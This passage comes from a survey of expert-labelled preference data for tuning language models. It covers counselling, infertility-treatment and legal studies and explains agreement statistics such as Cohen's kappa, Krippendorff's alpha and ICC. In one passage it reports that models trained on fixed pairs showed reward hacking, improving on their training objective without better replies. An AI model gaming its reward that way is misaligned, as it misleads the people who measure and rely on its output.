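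In the live course, assistants preferred GPT-4o's comments to the SFT model's on the first assignment. On the three unaffected assignments that came later, they chose the DPO model's comments more often than GPT-4o's, by 1.5 to 13.7 percentage points. But only one assistant marked each problem and no problem appeared twice, so a change of marker or topic could explain part of the shift.

### Counselling replies with GPT-4o as judge

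Zhang and colleagues tuned Llama models on PsyCoPref, the counselling dataset that GPT-4o had labelled, and then had GPT-4o compare the models' replies with its own. The 8-billion-parameter model won 29.3% of these comparisons before DPO and 72.9% after.

An iterative version of DPO reached 87.0%. In each round, the current model wrote eight replies to a client's message, and a reward model trained on PsyCoPref scored them. The highest- and lowest-scoring replies formed a new pair for DPO. Unlike the original pairs, these came from the model being tuned, so training addressed the model's current mistakes.

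Reply length accounted for part of the tuned models' advantage. When Zhang and colleagues told the models to keep their replies about as long as GPT-4o's, the win rate against GPT-4o was 18.5% for the untuned model, 49.3% for the DPO model and 77.0% for the iterative model. The DPO model went from a clear lead over GPT-4o to a draw, but it still did far better than the untuned model.

GPT-4o applied the same seven principles when it labelled the training data and when it judged the results, so a high win rate might only mean that the model had learned how GPT-4o applies them. To check, Zhang and colleagues asked the two psychotherapists who had validated the dataset to compare 200 pairs of replies from the iterative model and GPT-4o. The therapists preferred the iterative model overall, with and without the length limit, and agreed with GPT-4o's verdict in 82.5% of cases. Without the limit,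 they found the iterative model's replies less clear than GPT-4o's.

The therapists' verdict makes it unlikely that only GPT-4o would see an improvement. But Zhang and colleagues did not train a model by SFT on the preferred replies, so their results don't show whether the improvement depended on the rejected ones. They also found that the win rate of models trained on the fixed pairs rose and then fell during training. They interpret this as reward hacking, in which a model keeps improving on its training objective without improving its replies.

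### Treatment plans for infertility

A model can also do better on automatic measures without specialists liking its answers more. *The Alignment Paradox of Medical Large Language Models in Infertility Care* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2026) used 8,201 patient records from one hospital in Chengdu, China. A model had to use each patient's history and test results to give its reasoning, the type of infertility, an initial diagnosis, a treatment strategy, an ovarian stimulation protocol and a starting hormone dose.

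Liu and colleagues first applied SFT to OpenBioLLM-8B, an open biomedical model. They then trained one copy of the tuned model with DPO and another with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement-learning method. In GRPO, the model wrote five answers for each case, and they scored each answer against the patient's record. Training then made answers that scored above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. The score covered the type of infertility, the treatment strategy, the protocol and the dose, but not the reasoning or the initial diagnosis.

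| Measure on 821 unseen cases | SFT | DPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of infertility, accuracy | 92.57% | 92.20% | 92.57% |
| Treatment strategy, accuracy | 73.81% | 75.03% | 76.49% |
| Stimulation protocol, accuracy | 63.70% | 60.90% | 62.36% |
| Starting dose, average error in units | 43.88 | 45.12 | 44.94 |
| Initial diagnosis, at least one match | 87.45% | 41.29% | 89.40% |
| Initial diagnosis, all matched | 16.08% | 4.63% | 20.32% |

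GRPO had the highest average accuracy over the first three measures, but its lead was small. Its gain of 2.7 percentage points over SFT on treatment strategy was no longer statistically significant after Liu and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons. SFT remained the best method for the protocol and the dose.

DPO roughly matched SFT on most measures but more than halved the share of cases with a matching diagnosis. In an earlier version of the paper with the same title, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) explain how they made the 1,678 pairs. Each preferred output combined the diagnosis and plan in the patient's record with reasoning that ChatGPT-4o wrote, following examples prepared by two specialists. The rejected output was the SFT model's answer to the same case. No specialist compared the two answers.

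In 300 of these pairs, the SFT model had chosen the same treatment strategy and protocol as the physician, yet its answer still counted as rejected. DPO therefore penalized some answers whose treatment plans were right. In other pairs, the model's protocol may have been a reasonable alternative, since Liu and colleagues note that several protocols can suit one patient. They think diagnosis collapsed because the two answers shared long stretches of text, which diluted the signal from the parts that differed, but they did not test this explanation.

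Accuracy on treatment strategy fell from 75% to 12% after a second pass through the pairs and was 9.4% after a longer run of up to ten passes, so too little training was not the problem. GRPO used the same cases and physicians' decisions but no rejected outputs, and its diagnoses improved slightly. The physicians' decisions alone were therefore not enough to cause DPO's collapse, which must have involved the rejected outputs or the way DPO used them.

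Two specialists, both co-authors of the paper, then reviewed 100 cases without knowing which method had produced which answer. They chose the SFT model's answer as the best in 51.2% of cases, the GRPO model's in 26.2%, and the physician's recorded plan, with reasoning from ChatGPT-4o, in 22.6%. Liu and colleagues suggest that the reward for correct final fields gave GRPO no incentive to preserve the reasoning that clinicians look for. They also warn against concluding that the models outperformed physicians, because the models' answers were more complete than the concise recorded plans.

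The preference for SFT over GRPO came mostly from one reviewer, who favoured SFT in 77.5% of direct comparisons, while the other favoured it in 54%. When they rated the answers from 1 to 5, the reviewers gave the same score only 41% of the time, and their weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more heavily, was 0.05. Kappa can be misleadingly low when nearly all scores are 4 or 5, as they were here, but two measures designed for that situation were still only 0.26 and 0.32.

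The SFT model's average ratings were also only slightly higher, at 4.17 against 4.08 for reasoning and 4.21 against 4.09 for feasibility. The 2025 version reported both differences as statistically significant, but the 2026 version, which used a test better suited to ratings and a different correction, found that neither was (p = 0.07 and 0.06). Liu and colleagues call the expert findings exploratory, which seems right. The specialists did not review the DPO model's answers, so their preference for SFT is evidence against GRPO but not against preference tuning.

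### What the experts contributed

In several of these projects, the experts' knowledge entered through the preferred outputs, which SFT can learn from too. Neither SFT nor DPO would have had anything to learn from without the physician's decisions about patient messages, so the whole improvement from the untuned model to the DPO model is due to the physician. The additional gain from DPO over SFT instead combines the effects of the rejected outputs, the DPO loss and the extra training. It could be measured even if no expert had ranked anything, as with GPT-4's summaries.

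The experts who shaped the training data often also helped judge the results. Sencar and colleagues relied on the scholars who had developed their framework, and Woodrow and colleagues relied on staff from the same course. Such judges can tell whether a model has learned their standards, which is what a course team wants to know. But outside experts, such as clinicians from another hospital reviewing a treatment plan, might judge the output differently.

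To measure what expert ranking adds, researchers would need to keep the outputs and training method fixed and change only who ranks the outputs. None of these experiments did so. PsyCoPref would suit this test. Researchers could tune one model on GPT-4o's labels and another on a therapist's labels for the same pairs, then have other therapists judge the results. The two therapists who validated the dataset mostly agreed with GPT-4o's labels, so few labels would change and the test would need many comparisons to detect a difference. The result might also depend on which therapist did the labelling, because the two agreed with each other on 87% of the validation pairs, about as often as they agreed with GPT-4o.

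## How far do experts agree, and how is agreement measured?

The two psychotherapists who checked PsyCoPref made the same choice in 174 of 200 pairs, or 87%. This figure is the raw agreement, the share of items on which two annotators give the same answer. It is hard to judge on its own, because two people choosing at random would already agree on about half of the pairs. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

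$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if each annotator chose answers at the same rates but without regard to the item. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance-level agreement and negative for agreement below chance.

### Kappa from a two-by-two table

Zhang and colleagues gave no kappa for the therapists, but their figures are enough to calculate one. If neither therapist declared a tie, only one table fits both their agreement with each other and the number of GPT-4o's labels that each of them matched:

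| | Second therapist matches the label | Second therapist rejects the label | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First therapist matches the label | 164 | 20 | 184 |
| First therapist rejects the label | 6 | 10 | 16 |
| Total | 170 | 30 | 200 |

The first therapist matched the label in 92% of pairs and the second in 85%. If their choices were otherwise unrelated, both would match it in 0.92 × 0.85 = 78.2% of pairs and both would reject it in 0.08 × 0.15 = 1.2%. Chance agreement is therefore 79.4%, and kappa is (0.870 − 0.794) / (1 − 0.794) = 0.37.

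That kappa is low for 87% agreement because of how the choices were coded. If the researchers had instead recorded whether each therapist chose the left or the right output, with the preferred output on each side half the time, the therapists would still agree on 87% of pairs, but chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.74. This higher value describes how consistently the therapists chose between two outputs, while the lower one describes how far they agreed on which of GPT-4o's labels were wrong. A kappa for preference pairs is hard to interpret unless the researchers also explain their coding.

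### Rare labels

Kappa can also be low because one answer is rare. *PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, 2026) asked members of the public, rather than experts, to compare two messages that an AI agent might send on a user's behalf. The annotators, who came from the paid-study site Prolific, chose the better message and marked whether each one leaked sensitive information and whether it omitted something the task required.

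Pairs of annotators agreed almost equally often on leaks (78.4%) and omissions (75.8%), but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.558 for leaks and only 0.120 for omissions. Annotators marked an omission in 16.5% of messages. Two people who marked omissions at random at that rate would agree on 0.165² + 0.835² = 72.4% of messages, mostly because neither marked an omission. Kappa for omissions is therefore (0.758 − 0.724) / (1 − 0.724) = 0.12. For leaks, the published figures imply chance agreement of about 51%.

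The annotators really did disagree about omissions, although Tamber and colleagues attribute the low kappa largely to the rarity of the label. At these rates, both members of a pair marked an omission in only about 4.4% of cases. When one annotator marked an omission, a second would have confirmed it only about 27% of the time, compared with 16.5% by chance. One likely reason is that the annotators saw the two messages but not the emails and other records behind them, so they could usually spot an omission only if the other message contained the missing information.

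Some researchers also report a prevalence-adjusted kappa, $2p_o - 1$, which assumes that chance agreement is always 50%. For omissions it would be 0.52, even though the annotators rarely found the same ones. Reporting how often the label occurs is more informative here than adding another correction.

Raw agreement and kappa can rank two sets of judgements in opposite orders. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026), ten physicians marked models' answers to 200 exam-style questions as correct or incorrect. They agreed on 89.1% of the answers from Gemma 3 4B, a small model that was seldom right, with a kappa of 0.618. For the larger Gemma 3 27B, agreement was lower (82.9%) but kappa was higher (0.656).

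### Several experts and several grades

Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more than two annotators, who need not be the same people for every item. Here $p_o$ is the share of annotator pairs that gave the same answer to an item, averaged over all items, and $p_e$ comes from how often the whole group used each answer.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

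where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ the disagreement expected by chance. It allows for missing answers and can count some disagreements as worse than others. The German physicians also rated each question as easy, medium or hard. Philipp and colleagues squared the distance between ratings, so "easy" against "hard" counted four times as much as a difference of one step. Alpha was 0.208 for difficulty, compared with 0.598 for correctness.

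A weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses, so it can be high even when exact matches are uncommon. In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues, 2026), agreement between physicians ranged from 67% to 95% across five grading tasks and was lowest on diagnostic cases with a 19-point scale. A model that Buckley and colleagues tuned to grade like the physicians matched their scores on only 61% of these cases, but its kappa was 0.80.

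For numerical ratings, researchers often use the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between items:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{items}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{items}} + \sigma^2_{\text{raters}} + \sigma^2_{\text{error}}}$$

Each $\sigma^2$ is a variance. The rater term grows when some raters are stricter than others, and the error term covers everything else. "ICC" can also refer to the share of variation from another source, such as the raters. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 yes-or-no grades from 186 physicians and reported an ICC of 2.4% for the physicians. They contrast this with an ICC of 0.43 between clinicians on MedHELM, another medical benchmark. But the MedHELM figure measures how far clinicians' ratings coincide, so higher is better, whereas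 the 2.4% measures how much the grades depended on who was grading, so lower is better.

### Agreement in different fields

HealthBench physicians judged whether an answer met a written criterion, such as advising emergency care. Borgohain and Mariathas found that the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Nearly all cases had exactly two graders, so raw agreement was about 77.5%. Because 77% of the grades were "met", chance agreement was about 65%, which implies a kappa of roughly 0.36. OpenAI's HealthBench paper reports 55% to 75% agreement between physicians. That range probably refers to a different statistic, since a score that weights "met" and "not met" equally ranged from 0.57 to 0.73 across topics.

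Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues (2026) also had physicians write their own answers to every task in HealthBench Professional, the successor to HealthBench, and the best AI system outscored the physicians. These scores measure how well physicians answer rather than how far they agree when grading.

Three further sources measure agreement on which of two outputs is better. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) describes 5,651 pairs of long research reports, with three experts judging each pair. For *AgenticFinBench* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2026), senior finance experts compared AI systems' answers to real financial requests. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied two general-purpose datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, whose prompts come mostly from ordinary users.

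| Dataset | Source | Judges | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novartis pilots | Choung and colleagues | 9 and 14 chemists | – | 0.40 and 0.32 (Fleiss) |
| PsyCoPref | Zhang and colleagues | 2 psychotherapists | 87% | 0.37 or 0.74, depending on coding |
| PRMB | Zhou and colleagues | 3 therapy practitioners | 84% unanimous | – |
| LegalRewardBench | Huang and colleagues | 2 people per pair | 79% | – |
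| AgenticFinBench | *AgenticFinBench* | 2 finance experts per pair | 71% | – |
| Research reports | *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics* | 3 experts per pair | 71.4% | 0.428 (Fleiss) |
| PrivacyAlign | Tamber and colleagues | Members of the public | 78.1% | 0.606 (Cohen) |
| MultiPref | Zhang, Wang and colleagues | 4 annotators per pair | – | 0.268 (weighted) |
| HelpSteer2 | Zhang, Wang and colleagues | 3 to 5 annotators per pair | – | 0.389 (weighted) |

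The table doesn't show that expertise leads to agreement. Members of the public had a higher kappa on privacy than chemists did on molecules or experts did on research reports. The numbers can't be used to rank the fields, because they measure different things.

Unanimity among three people is harder to reach than agreement between two. The experts on research reports were unanimous on 57.8% of pairs, although any two of them agreed on 71.4%. When three people choose between two options, at least two must agree, so in a split vote one of the three possible pairs of people still agrees. PRMB's 84% unanimity therefore corresponds to pairwise agreement of 84% + 16%/3, or about 89%, which is slightly above the therapists' 87% on PsyCoPref.

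Experts also usually agree more often with a group's majority than with individual colleagues. A German physician agreed with the majority of the other nine in 88.3% of cases but with a single colleague in only 84.1%. Agreement between two experts is therefore not a strict ceiling for a model. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics* treats 71.4% as a practical upper bound for models trained on its labels, but a model that had learned the majority view could exceed it if the test labels were majority votes.

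The weighted kappas for MultiPref and HelpSteer2 also reflect how strongly annotators preferred an output. HelpSteer2's annotators scored each output from 1 to 5 rather than choosing between outputs, and Zhang, Wang and colleagues took the difference between scores as the preference. They also included pairs with high disagreement that the public version of HelpSteer2 leaves out, so a kappa calculated from the public version would probably be higher.

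Agreement also depends on what experts are asked to judge. The finance experts agreed on 71% of overall preferences, with ties allowed, but on 85% to 93% of narrower judgements, such as whether an answer met a criterion or whether the system's records supported a claim. Experts choosing an overall preference must weigh several qualities against one another, and they may weigh them differently even when they see the same strengths and faults.

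Zhang, Wang and colleagues found something similar when they examined why annotators disagreed. Length contributed to 38% of the disagreements they studied in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2, while errors in the outputs contributed to 14% and 24%. They concluded that most disagreements came from differences in taste or unclear prompts rather than annotators' mistakes. Specialists might disagree for other reasons.

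Choung and colleagues used repeated pairs in the Novartis pilots to measure how consistent each chemist was. Kappa between a chemist's earlier and later choices averaged 0.60 in the first pilot and 0.59 in the second, though individual values ranged from 0.16 to 1. Kappa between different chemists was lower, at 0.40 and 0.32. Random slips alone would have made the two kinds of agreement about equal, so some disagreements reflect lasting differences in judgement. Dividing the kappa between chemists by the kappa for repeated choices gives a rough estimate of how well chemists would agree if they never slipped, with a kappa of 0.54 to 0.67. Choung and colleagues suggest that chemists relied on personal experience when neither molecule was clearly better.

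### Clear quality gaps raise agreement

The same experts will agree more often if the outputs they compare differ more in quality. If two experts choose independently and the Bradley–Terry model describes their choices, they will agree on 50% of pairs when the outputs' scores are equal, 61% when the scores differ by 1, 79% when they differ by 2 and 91% when they differ by 3.

Several of the datasets with high agreement favour pairs whose answers differ clearly in quality. PsyCoPref and LegalRewardBench set a minimum score difference, and PRMB uses deliberate faults. For PrivacyAlign, Tamber and colleagues kept a pair only if at least two of three model judges agreed on which message was better. The agreement figures cover only the pairs that remained, and the same experts would probably agree less often on closer pairs, such as two answers from successive versions of a tuned model.

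By contrast, *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a legal study, made the choices difficult on purpose. A language model wrote legal documents at three intended levels of quality. With some ways of creating these levels, an automated judge picked the document intended to be better up to 90% of the time. The researchers chose a method for which it did so only 69% of the time for the top two levels and 67% for the lower two. When 51 practising lawyers compared the documents, a lawyer's choice matched the majority of the others in 66.2% of cases. The lawyers usually saw different versions of the documents, which may have lowered agreement further. For these reasons, the figure does not show that lawyers are less reliable than therapists.

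HealthBench physicians also disagreed more often when a question was ambiguous or lacked context (28.0% of cases) than when it involved no uncertainty (13.2%). When the medical evidence itself was uncertain, the rate was almost the same as with no uncertainty, at 13.4%. Clearer prompts might therefore improve agreement, but the type of uncertainty explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

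### Choices against ratings

The format of the question can also affect agreement. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared choices with ratings, using the same experts and images. Fifteen specialists in Chinese painting, five for each of three genres, judged 150 paintings on five qualities, including composition and brush technique. Each specialist rated the 50 paintings in one genre from 1 to 5 and also chose between pairs of them, with ties allowed.

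The researchers turned each expert's answers into a ranking and combined the five rankings into a consensus. Rankings based on choices put two paintings in the same order as the consensus 78.7% of the time, compared with 69.4% for rankings based on ratings. Kendall's W, which measures agreement among several rankings on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.795 for choices and 0.697 for ratings. It was higher for choices in 14 of the 15 combinations of genre and quality.

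Zhao and colleagues report that choices kept their advantage over ratings when both methods used the same number of judgements. More answers usually produce a steadier ranking, but the advantage doesn't seem to come only from the experts having made 45,900 choices and 3,750 ratings. Another explanation is that a five-point scale gives many of the 50 paintings the same rating and so can't put them in order. Choosing between two paintings avoids these ties but doesn't show whether both are good or both are poor. Zhao and colleagues therefore used choices to order the paintings and the ratings on which the experts agreed to fix the scale.

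The lawyers in *JudgmentBench* also did better when choosing between documents than when scoring them. They picked the document with the higher intended quality in 66.9% of comparisons. When they scored documents separately against detailed lists of criteria, that document scored higher in only 54.2% of comparisons, with ties counted as half. Each choice took a median of 1.9 minutes, and each score took a median of 4.7 minutes.

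Better documents were usually longer, though, and the lawyers may have used length as a guide. Yang, Chen and colleagues regenerated lower-quality documents to reverse which document in each pair was longer, and had lawyers judge 300 of the new pairs. They estimated that about 66% of the lawyers' success above chance was associated with length. Without that part, the success rate for choices would be about 56%, close to the rate for scores. The result shows that experts can be quick and fairly consistent partly because they respond to the same superficial feature, although length may be a legitimate sign of quality in legal work, since a thorough analysis takes space.

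### From agreement to an error rate

For training, the more useful number is how many labels are wrong. One can estimate it from agreement under strong assumptions. Suppose that each pair has a right answer, and that two annotators each choose the wrong output with probability $e$, independently of each other. They agree when both are right, with probability $(1-e)^2$, or both wrong, with probability $e^2$. Agreement $A$ is therefore

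$$A = (1-e)^2 + e^2 = 1 - 2e(1-e), \qquad\text{so}\qquad e = \frac{1 - \sqrt{2A - 1}}{2}$$

taking the solution in which annotators are right more often than wrong. Agreement of 78%, about the level for PrivacyAlign's preferences, implies that $e$ is about 13%. If a dataset had one such label per pair, 13% would also be its expected flip rate, the share of labels that point the wrong way. Agreement of 87% implies 7%, and 71% implies about 18%.

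Annotators' mistakes are independent if one annotator's mistake on a pair does not make a mistake by the other more likely. This assumption appears to be wrong for the therapy data. If PRMB's three practitioners had departed from the labels independently, all three would have agreed on about 74% of pairs, but they agreed on 84%. On PsyCoPref, both therapists rejected GPT-4o's label in 10 pairs, compared with between two and three expected under independence. The therapists may have been right about some of these pairs and made the same mistake on others.

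The assumption also fails when some answers are harder to judge than others. The German physicians' pairwise agreement of 84.1% implies an error rate of about 9%. If errors were independent and equally likely on every answer, the majority of nine physicians would almost always be right, and a tenth physician would match it about 91% of the time, but the actual figure was 88.3%. Some answers probably divided the whole panel while others caused almost no disagreement, in which case the formula underestimates the average error rate.

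Shared mistakes have the same effect. If experts were trained on the same outdated guideline, or all favoured the longer output, they would agree more often while their labels became less accurate. The formula has no meaning where there is no right answer. A chemist who disagrees with the majority about which molecule to pursue may have made an error or may hold a different, defensible view, and we cannot tell which from agreement alone.

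## Does agreement among experts show that a label is right?

Agreement is evidence of reliability, the degree to which the same or other annotators would give the same labels again. Dataset builders also need validity, the degree to which the labels measure what the builders intend. Kappa, alpha and the ICC compare annotators only with one another, so they measure reliability but not validity.

Raters can agree closely with one another without measuring what they were asked to measure. In SummEval, a benchmark of news summaries, sixteen systems each summarised 100 articles, and two panels, one of three experts and one of five crowdworkers, rated all 1,600 summaries for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared the panels. For coherence, the average rating had a reliability of 0.79 among the experts and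 0.83 among the crowdworkers, where 1 is the maximum. But the two panels' averages were almost unrelated, with correlations from 0.006 to 0.072 across the four qualities, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect match. At least one panel can't have been measuring these qualities as the researchers meant them, and we can't tell which from the agreement figures.

Narayanan doesn't claim that the experts were right. The crowdworkers' ratings look doubtful, because they differed no more between the 16 systems than they would by chance. But the experts' agreement came partly from the procedure. They rated the summaries twice and saw one another's first scores before the second round. Their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.41 in the first round, below the crowdworkers' 0.49, and rose to 0.71 in the second. The experts may have corrected their mistakes or moved towards their colleagues' scores.

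Reliability does set an upper limit on validity. If labels have reliability $R$, their correlation with the truth cannot exceed its square root:

$$|\text{corr}(\text{label}, \text{truth})| \le \sqrt{R}$$

A reliability of 0.83 allows a correlation of up to 0.91, but the actual correlation could be anything lower, including zero. So when there is a single right answer, low agreement means that many labels are inaccurate, but high agreement doesn't show that they are accurate.

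### Three psychiatrists with different standards

Experts can also disagree without anyone being careless. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) studied this in responses to people with psychiatric symptoms. They wrote the users' messages, varying how severe the symptoms were and how openly the user described them. Four language models (GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2) wrote 360 responses. Three certified psychiatrists then scored every response on eight factors, from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), without knowing which model had written it. They had first spent 90 minutes together reviewing the scales, rating practice examples and discussing their differences.

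The table gives the ICC for a single rater and each psychiatrist's average score.

| Factor | ICC | Rater A | Rater B | Rater C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
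| Relevance | 0.256 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Practical advice and encouragement | 0.274 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

Jafari and colleagues used a guideline that rates an ICC below 0.40 as poor, and every factor's ICC was below 0.40. If each response had one true score for boundaries, ratings with an ICC of 0.087 could correlate with those true scores at no more than about 0.29. Averaging the three psychiatrists' scores raised the ICCs to between 0.22 and 0.56.

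The psychiatrists disagreed most about responses to users with hallucinations or suicidal thoughts, where ratings were on average 0.60 points from the mean of the three psychiatrists' ratings. The average distance was 0.57 for self-harm and 0.46 for attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), the topic with the least disagreement. Jafari and colleagues stress that experts disagreed most where mistakes are most dangerous. The gap between suicidal thoughts and ADHD was statistically significant (p = 0.022), but it was only 0.14 points on a five-point scale. The two topics were also near opposite ends of the ten topics ranked by disagreement, where a large gap is easier to find by chance.

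After the ratings, the researchers interviewed each psychiatrist for 45 to 60 minutes. Rater A first asked whether a response could hurt someone and was fairly lenient with safe but limited responses. Rater B cared most about whether the user would seek help, and worried that a safe but cold reply would make someone close the chat. Rater C looked for attention to the user's culture and circumstances, and for a clear statement of what an AI cannot do.

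The clash is clearest in their scores for boundaries. Rater C gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2, and explained in the interview that a response earned a high score only if it reminded users that they were talking to an AI, not a professional. Rater A was satisfied if a response suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. Rater C gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 responses that Rater A scored 4.

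Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists applied coherent but incompatible approaches, and that averaging their ratings produces a standard that none of them holds. Suppose a response advises the user to see a doctor but never mentions that it comes from an AI. Rater A gives it 4, Rater C gives it 2, and the average is 3. In the scoring guide, a 3 means that a response has a partial disclaimer but is still slightly too directive. Neither psychiatrist would have described this response that way, and it has no disclaimer.

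### Does the result carry over to preference pairs?

Each of the three approaches belongs to only one rater, so the study can't separate a clinical philosophy from a personal habit of scoring. The researchers also searched the interviews for explanations of disagreements they had already found, and people can usually give a reason for a score afterwards. Unlike the chemists in the Novartis pilots, the psychiatrists never judged the same item twice, so nobody knows how much of their disagreement came from each rater's own inconsistency. Jafari and colleagues present the study as proof that such disagreement exists and call for replication with other panels.

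Some of the disagreement may come from the scoring guide. Its description of a score of 2 for boundaries begins with "No disclaimer", and Rater C may have read that literally. A 4 requires both a clear statement of the AI's role and a referral to professional care when needed, so a response with a referral but no statement of its role fits neither level well. A clearer guide could have brought the scores together, but its writers would still have had to settle the question that divided the raters, which is whether an AI must always identify itself.

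The harm scores also fit poorly with the interpretation that Rater C was the strictest psychiatrist. In the scoring guide, a 5 for severity or likelihood means no foreseeable harm, so if Rater C followed the guide, Rater C's high scores mean that this psychiatrist considered the responses safer than the other raters did. Jafari and colleagues read the scores the opposite way, as a sign that Rater C saw the most harm, which would match Rater C's low scores elsewhere.

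The panel had only one calibration session, so more calibration might have helped. Jafari and colleagues doubt it, partly because long discussions can make experts conform, but they still list it as a possibility.

For preference tuning, the most important limitation is that the psychiatrists rated responses instead of choosing between them. A strict rater and a lenient one can give very different scores and still pick the same winner, but both the ICC and alpha count a constant difference in strictness as disagreement. Alpha for boundaries was −0.203, which Jafari and colleagues interpret as some raters scoring high when others scored low. But if one rater gave every response a 4 and another gave every response a 2, alpha would be about −1, even though they never ranked two responses in opposite orders. Rater C gave so many 2s for boundaries that about 85% of all possible pairs of responses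 would be ties on those scores. Converting the scores into preferences would therefore produce many ties and fewer conflicts than one would expect from the alpha.

Other differences would remain after the conversion. Rater B's scores for empathy and boundaries correlated at 0.90, and Rater C's at 0.05. These two psychiatrists could easily disagree about whether a warm reply without a disclaimer is better than a cooler reply with one. The researchers have released their data, so this can be tested. All four models appear to have answered the same 90 messages, which would give 540 pairs of responses to the same message.

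The criticism of averaging also changes when experts vote on pairs. If three experts must each choose one of two outputs, the majority label always matches the choice of at least two of them. Taken together, however, the majority labels may match nobody's view. In this invented example, each psychiatrist ranks three replies to the same message:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
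| Rater A | Cautious reply | Warm reply | Culturally specific reply |
| Rater B | Warm reply | Culturally specific reply | Cautious reply |
| Rater C | Culturally specific reply | Cautious reply | Warm reply |

The panel prefers the cautious reply to the warm one, the warm reply to the culturally specific one, and the culturally specific reply to the cautious one, each by two votes to one. These majority preferences form a cycle, even though each psychiatrist's own ranking is consistent. The Bradley–Terry model gives each output a single score, so its best fit here is the same score for all three replies. A reward model would then score the replies as if the psychiatrists had no preference, although all three have firm ones.

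### Why annotators disagree

Zhang, Wang and colleagues studied disagreement between annotators in two general-purpose datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. They found opposing preferences in 39% of MultiPref's pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2's, leaving out pairs on which the annotators had at most slight preferences. They sorted the causes of disagreement into ten types, several of which could apply to the same pair.

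Length was the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets. Annotators also disagreed about formatting (20% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 32% in HelpSteer2), taste in creative writing (14% and 22%) and how technical an answer should be (10% in both). Unclear requests contributed to 20% and 22%. For example, one user asked a model to pretend to be a database server. One output described such a server and the other began to act as one, and both are sensible readings of the request. Four more types of disagreement involved refusals, including whether a model should refuse at all and which of two refusals was better.

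The researchers inferred these causes from the pairs and didn't ask the annotators for their reasons. When three of the researchers independently assigned causes to the same pairs, their kappa was just under 0.6, so the percentages are approximate. The annotators were also crowdworkers, and specialists comparing two treatment plans may care less about formatting, though MedArena's votes suggest they still care about it.

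Medical requests can be unclear in much the same way, because an isolated message leaves out most of what a clinician would know about the patient. Rater B described having to picture the person who would receive each response, and said, "I might imagine a different person than you do." This may be why the HealthBench physicians disagreed more often when a question lacked context. Giving raters more context about each case would probably reduce this kind of disagreement.

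HealthBench also allows a larger test of whether doctors disagree because they have different outlooks. If some physicians were generally stricter than others, knowing who graded an answer would help to predict the grade. Yet Borgohain and Mariathas traced only 2.4% of the variation to differences between physicians and 15.8% to differences between criteria. The remaining 81.8% was specific to the individual case. This seems to count against the psychiatrists' three outlooks as a general explanation, but a physician's outlook could make them strict about disclaimers and lenient about empathy, which would cancel out in an overall measure of strictness. Because nearly every case had only two graders, such patterns would mostly be counted in the 81.8%.

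A majority vote removes these differences from the training labels. Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained reward models on majority labels and found that the models scored one output above the other by about as much when annotators had split as when they had agreed. Training on every annotator's label didn't solve the problem.

### Chemists who agreed on the wrong answer

In some fields, researchers can compare the experts' shared judgement with a physical measurement. Many drugs work by binding to a pocket in a protein, and software can predict positions, called poses, that a molecule might take there. An experiment on a crystal of the protein and molecule can reveal the molecule's real position. In *Pyrite*, Srivastava, Lim and colleagues (2026) gave experts two predicted poses of the same molecule and asked which was closer to the crystal structure.

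The five chemists averaged more than ten years' experience with computer-aided drug design and related methods. Each of the 750 pairs of poses went to two of them, giving 1,500 annotations. They could rotate the poses in three dimensions, view a map of the contacts between molecule and protein, and download the files for closer analysis. They also saw an estimate of the binding energy and a count of unusual torsion angles, which describe how far parts of a molecule are twisted around a bond. For every pair, they listed points in favour of each pose and explained their choice in at least 150 characters, which makes it unlikely that they chose at random.

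Pairs of chemists agreed 77% of the time, but their accuracy was much lower, as the table shows. Structures count as older if the public database released them before 30 September 2021.

| Method | Older structures, 485 pairs | Newer structures, 265 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Chemists, counting "about the same" as wrong | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Chemists, leaving out "about the same" | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Always choosing the lower energy estimate | 0.32 | 0.34 |
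| Simple statistical classifier | – | 0.64 |

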